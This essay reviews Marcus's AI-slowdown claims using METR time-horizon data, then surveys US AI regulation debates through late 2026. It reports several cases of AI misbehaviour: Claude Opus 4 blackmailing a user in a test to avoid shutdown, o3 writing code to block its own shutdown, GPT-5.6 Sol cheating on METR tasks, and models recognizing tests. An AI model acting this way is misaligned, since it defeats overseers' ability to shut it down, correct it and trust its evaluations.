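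The figures available in August 2025 already fit Marcus's account badly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the length of software task AI could complete had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. It also noted that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump. GPT-5 disappointed people who expected a leap, but progress had sped up a little.

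### The time horizon after Marcus's essay

Those figures rely on tests by METR, a research group in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the AI's chance of success as

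1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the AI completes half the time.

GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't mean that GPT-5 worked for two hours or could do everything a person can do in that time.

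Five weeks after Marcus's essay, Witt reported METR's finding that the length of tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months, and recently every four. GPT-5 had also built a simple AI that identified primates by their calls, a job that would take a human engineer about six hours. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had never managed it. Witt also reported failures that Marcus would have recognized. AI systems made illegal chess moves, and none had solved a 20-minute puzzle about a mathematical function.

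According to Witt, the trend pointed to AI completing half of week-long tasks in late 2027 or early 2028. Going from GPT-5's horizon to a 40-hour week takes slightly more than four doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would reach 40 hours in about January 2028, which matches his date, but if it doubles every four months, it would do so by the end of 2026.

The faster rate was closer to what happened. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the record in January was about five hours, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report in The Information that models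 including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal didn't give the success rate. If it was METR's usual 50 percent, AI reached Witt's threshold about a year early.

The estimates for individual models have become very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's old set took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 if it left them out and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR endorsed none of these figures. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its figures for how long people take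 are estimates.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the time horizons of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error could more than double or halve a model's horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so some of the early growth was easier to achieve than the chart suggests. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. All the growth since GPT-5 is in that range, so this criticism does little to support Marcus's argument.

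Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. One was Epoch's own Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 on that index, four points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and says AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

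### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

Marcus has a better case on work that a computer can't grade. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reported that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

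METR saw the same weakness in its tests of individual models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on some of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the model's upper limit. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

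In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR's chart with records of work inside AI companies. Naam found that at an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on the chart were 33 times the task length that OpenAI recorded in-house and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the in-house lengths as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from the chart.

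Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to the project, so a job that takes them two hours might take an experienced employee much less. The in-house records also depend on which jobs employees hand over, and some of those may be impossible. An 80 percent standard is also demanding. Even Naam found slow but continuing growth at OpenAI.

High scores on tests don't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's own index.

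### Whether scaling alone is enough

Marcus's essay makes one claim about speed and one about method. He was wrong about speed, because AI kept improving after GPT-5, and it improved faster than before on tasks whose results can be checked.

His narrower claim was that more data and hardware would not be enough without new ideas. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and developers reward the ones that succeed. It works best where a computer can check the answer, which may be why models are so much better at mathematics than at choosing a research question. So developers did more than train bigger models to predict more text.

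The companies did not abandon the recipe, however. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on both pre-training, in which the model learns from vast amounts of data, and reinforcement learning. Companies have also scaled up reinforcement learning. People who count that as scaling can say that scaling worked, while Marcus can say that it needed help, even if they agree on what the companies did.

It is too early to judge his prediction that neurosymbolic AI might overtake pure scaling by the end of the decade. He wrote that Amazon and Google DeepMind were already moving in that direction. Here too, the answer may depend on what counts as neurosymbolic, since a language model that writes and runs a computer program combines a neural network with a symbolic tool.

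### When AGI might arrive

Whether AGI by 2027 is still remote depends heavily on the definition. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has for years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent or more. He uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers about something much harder, unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047.

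The dates are almost 20 years apart, but the forecasters may disagree less than that suggests. An AI could match a typical person at most mental work long before machines could do every job better and more cheaply, including physical jobs like plumbing and surgery. The survey also predates reasoning models, and Legg has an interest in the success of the company he helped found, which is trying to build AGI.

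Test scores don't settle whether AGI is near. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI handles unfamiliar puzzles, it scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent depending on the software that connected it to the test, according to EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but it published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work.

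Marcus defined AGI as AI "as smart and as flexible as any human expert," a higher standard than Legg's. By that definition he may well be right about 2027, even though the slowdown he gave as his reason didn't happen.

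## The case for regulation, and the dispute over who writes the rules

Marcus wanted governments to regulate AI even though he thought AGI was far off. Three essays from 2023 had already argued for regulation because of the power of large companies and the harm AI was already doing, reasons that don't depend on when AGI arrives.

### Khan, Acemoglu and Johnson, and Wu

Khan (2023), in *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, based her case for regulation on the history of Web 2.0, the period from the mid-2000s when Facebook and Google built huge businesses on services that looked free. The two companies made their money by tracking their users, and they bought or shut out companies that threatened them. Khan thought better policy could have prevented this. She feared the same would happen with AI because a few companies control the computing power, cloud services and data that AI start-ups need.

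Khan's remedy was to enforce existing laws. Competition law forbids collusion, including through AI tools that set prices. The ban on deceptive practices covers scammers who write their messages with chatbots, and she said her agency would also look at the companies that supply the tools. Discrimination law applies when a biased system denies someone a job or a home.

A writer at the International Center for Law & Economics complained of finding no "here's how" in the essay beyond the advice that "enforcers and regulators must be vigilant." The complaint is about half right, because Khan named the laws and some of the conduct they cover, and her idea of going after toolmakers is fairly specific, but she announced no case and proposed no rule. Her main success story was IBM, which began selling software separately from its computers while under antitrust scrutiny. Bove (2023) recalled in *Lina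 Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* that the government's lawsuit against IBM lasted 13 years. An AI case that slow would outlast many generations of models.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Big Tech is bad. Big AI will be worse*, had less faith in regulators, whom they thought unable to control "anything larger than a kitten." They argued that whoever controls information holds power, with examples from the scribes of Mesopotamia to Facebook. Trade unions and new competitors had once restrained industrialists, but unions were now weak and few companies could afford to compete with Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent. They wanted Congress to give people ownership of the data that AI companies use and to limit surveillance, including by employers.

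Acemoglu and Johnson also wanted a corporate tax whose rate rises with a company's profit in dollars. Suppose the rate were 20 percent on the first $50 billion and 40 percent above that. A company earning $100 billion would pay $30 billion, while two companies earning $50 billion each would pay $20 billion between them, so shareholders would gain from a breakup. But they also thought generative AI needed more capital than steel mills did. If only a very large company can afford to train a leading model, breaking up the large ones may not produce more competitors. They described two companies as far ahead of everyone else. That soon changed, and Anthropic now competes with OpenAI and Google for the strongest model, but the field is still small.

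Wu's *In Regulating A.I., We May Be Doing Too Much. And Too Little* (November 2023) asked for rules against harms with real victims. His examples included fake nude images of high-school girls, a cloned voice that thieves used to steal $35 million, and a man who spent ten days in jail after facial recognition misidentified him. He wanted Congress to act against impersonation and manipulation, and to pass the privacy and child-protection laws it kept putting off.

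Wu gave two reasons not to regulate speculative dangers. Lawmakers may pick the wrong target, as Congress did in 1992 when it regulated digital audio tape to stop piracy, shortly before the internet made the format irrelevant. Complicated rules also favor established companies, which can afford lawyers. He noted that big technology companies were among the strongest advocates of AI regulation.

Waiting for harm before regulating works when the first case is small enough to learn from, as a deepfake scam is and an engineered pandemic would not be. Wu partly allowed for this, since he thought the White House was right to want standardized tests and independent oversight of catastrophic risk. He also suggested that language models might end up as "the Hula Hoop of the AI age," which shows that skeptical forecasts can go wrong too.

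### What the moratorium would have barred

By 2025 Congress was debating whether states should be able to regulate AI at all. The House's budget bill included a ten-year moratorium that would have kept states and local governments from enforcing rules written specifically for AI or automated decision-making, according to Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. A state could still have used its ordinary fraud law against someone who cheated people with a chatbot, but it could not have enforced a law written for hiring software.

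Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because such a bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that aren't about the budget out of these bills. Senate Republicans therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money, so a state could keep its AI laws by giving up the money. The Senate Commerce Committee released this version on June 5, the day Amodei's essay appeared, and tied it to $500 million in new funds, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported.

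### Amodei's argument

As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei was proposing rules for his rivals, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as for himself.

*Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook* (June 2025) opens with a test of Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's newest model. A user tells the model that he will soon shut it down and replace it. The model has access to his emails, some of which hint at an affair, and it threatens to forward them to his wife unless he changes his plans. Amodei stresses that this happened only in an experiment and compares it to a manufacturer testing a plane in a wind tunnel. He adds that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote code to prevent its own shutdown in a test, and that Google thought one of its Gemini models was close to being able to help people carry out cyberattacks.

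The wind tunnel comparison explains why a company would deliberately put a model in a situation it may never meet. But engineers can calculate how a plane will fly from wind tunnel results because the physics is the same in both places, and there is no such calculation for predicting a model's behavior in an office from staged blackmail. Models also sometimes recognize that they are in a test, as Hobbhahn showed Witt. Amodei claimed only that the model was capable of blackmail, which the experiment established.

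He then argued that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year moratorium. *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025) quotes his forecast that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years." The moratorium would keep the states from acting long after that. His argument doesn't depend on the forecast being accurate, because even if the change took six years, the moratorium would have four years left.

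Amodei said he sympathized with the worry that inconsistent state laws would burden companies and weaken the United States against China. But he objected that the moratorium came with no federal plan, so it would leave "no ability for states to act and no national policy as a backstop."

Amodei's alternative was a national transparency standard. Companies developing the most capable models would have to publish on their websites how they test the models and limit the dangers, along with the steps they take before releasing one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did much of this voluntarily, but he thought they might lose the incentive as the models grew more powerful. The disclosures would also help Congress decide whether to do more, he wrote in a passage that The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes. Until Congress acted, states could pass narrow transparency laws, which the national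 standard could later override.

### The replies in Reason

Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the blackmail test was "very contrived" and that people can simply turn an AI off without asking it. Amodei had already called the situation extreme, so they agreed on the first point. His second point doesn't account for the model's attempt to frighten the person who was going to shut it down, since being able to turn an AI off is little help if that person is afraid to do it.

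Mittelsteadt also thought that fifty state transparency laws would burden developers and might make their models harder to understand. Yet he called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go," and Amodei wanted that too. Unlike the moratorium's supporters, Amodei would let the states legislate until Congress passed a standard. One advantage of his approach is that companies facing a patchwork of state laws have a reason to press Congress for a national one, and a moratorium would have removed that reason.

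Mittelsteadt also objected that no American law would stop a hostile developer abroad. Every domestic safety law has this limit, and the models in Amodei's examples were all American.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute raised a stronger objection, pointing out that the leading state proposals included audits, liability and in some cases criminal penalties, so the choice was not between transparency rules and no rules. Amodei could recommend narrow state laws, but defeating the moratorium would protect the intrusive ones too. Amodei's best answer is that Congress could override a harmful law without freezing all the others, and that states can correct their own mistakes. Colorado did so in May 2026, when it replaced a broad law on discrimination by AI systems with a narrower one, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

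Reason itself alleged regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to suit themselves. It warned that regulation would keep new companies out of the market and protect existing companies' profits. Wu had made much the same point in 2023, and Amodei's standard would have required Anthropic to do little that it wasn't already doing.

Amodei answers that a company that can afford to train one of the most capable models can also afford to publish its tests, and that many of the incumbents were on the opposite side. The moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Bellan's *US Senate removes controversial 'AI moratorium' from budget bill* (2025) lists Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen among the moratorium's supporters.

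The lobbying is good evidence against the idea that big companies in general wanted state regulation. It doesn't rule out self-interest on Anthropic's part, because a company with a reputation for caution gains when its rivals have to disclose how careful they are. But a rule that benefits the company proposing it can still be a good rule. Even Mittelsteadt, who rejected most of the essay, wanted a national version of the disclosure rule.

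### The Senate vote and the state laws

Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents of the moratorium valued their own states' AI laws and disliked its threat to internet grants. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led a majority of Republican governors in writing to Congress to oppose it. PBS reported that parents whose children had died after online harms also asked lawmakers to remove it. There is no evidence that Amodei's essay changed a senator's vote.

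Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the 99-to-1 vote suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's sponsor, on a five-year version that exempted some state laws. According to Inside Privacy, when the deal collapsed, she co-sponsored the amendment that removed the whole provision, and every senator except Thom Tillis voted for it, including Cruz.

Congress rejected the idea again while working on the annual defense bill, according to Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). On December 11, 2025, President Trump then signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband grants. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so this one relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding.

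It isn't clear how far the administration has gone. In June 2026, the Associated Press story *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) said that the White House had given no indication of carrying out either threat. But Addicting Info reports that in April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law. The two accounts conflict unless the Associated Press was counting only lawsuits that the government itself started.

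The states kept passing laws. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. They must also protect whistleblowers and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, according to Addicting Info. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of large models to have protocols for preventing catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. Both laws resemble what Amodei had recommended to the states, and Anthropic supported both.

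Illinois went further and required an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. A developer whose policies promise very little could still pass such an audit.

### From publishing tests to blocking models

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation." He said Anthropic had backed transparency first because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. A law written then might have wasted effort on the wrong ones. Wu made the same argument about audio tape. Amodei said Anthropic had this problem with its own safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter very little could take up 95 percent of the work.

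He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that posed serious cybersecurity risks, had removed the doubt. His new proposal is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft. Outside testers would have to examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only if it presented unacceptable risks in one of those four areas, and there would be protections against political favoritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

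This adds the enforcement power missing from the wind-tunnel comparison. Wind tunnels help passengers partly because a regulator can ground an unsafe airplane, while the 2025 standard would only have required AI companies to publish their test results.

The capture objection is also stronger against the new proposal, since mandatory testing costs more than disclosure and could delay a smaller rival. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. How serious the problem would be depends on where the government sets the threshold and who pays the testers.

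Trump's order that month gave the government up to 30 days to assess new models before release. The review was voluntary, and the order did not let the government stop a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

### Newport on "doom trolling"

In a June 2026 Times guest essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the Georgetown University computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI companies of advertising dangers that they continue to create. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing about it. He argued that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and lobby to make the others stop, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to raise their share price, attract engineers or capture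 regulators.

Newport's argument leaves out a third possibility, roughly Anthropic's position. A company might believe the danger is real, expect less careful rivals to continue without it, and think it can do more good by continuing to develop AI and asking for rules that bind everyone. Newport replied that someone else's willingness to do wrong doesn't give a company the right to do the same. He is right that "they would build it anyway" is not enough to justify taking part. The company's participation also has to make the outcome safer, and Anthropic has a financial reason to believe that it does.

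One test of a company's sincerity is whether it will accept limits on itself. Amodei's 2026 proposal would let the government block Anthropic's models, which is some evidence that he means what he says, though the proposal would bind his competitors too. Newport mentioned in passing that Amodei had called for regulation. Newport also wanted the government to make Trump's voluntary reviews mandatory, so he and Amodei agree on testing.

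His other suggestion, that the public should ridicule companies that issue dire warnings, conflicts with this. A company that expects ridicule for publishing an alarming test result has a reason to withhold the next one, and SB 53 and similar laws are meant to prevent that withholding.

Newport also described a recent case in which the government acted without a testing law. The administration put new versions of Mythos on an export-control list, citing national security, and Anthropic had to disable access for a time. Because the government can already do this without published standards, companies have a reason to want a law that defines when it can take such action.

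### The bills pending in December 2026

The three main bills before Congress are closer to Amodei's second proposal than to his first. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

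The three bills differ on who tests the models and how strict the rules are. MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both rely on independent organizations to check the models, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies. SAFE would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of SAFE's measures would not start for 18 months. SAFE has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none.

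None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. As recently as June, a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The new bills also leave states more room to regulate than Amodei did in 2025, when he was willing to let a national standard replace their laws.

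For now, the federal government relies on voluntary pledges. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.
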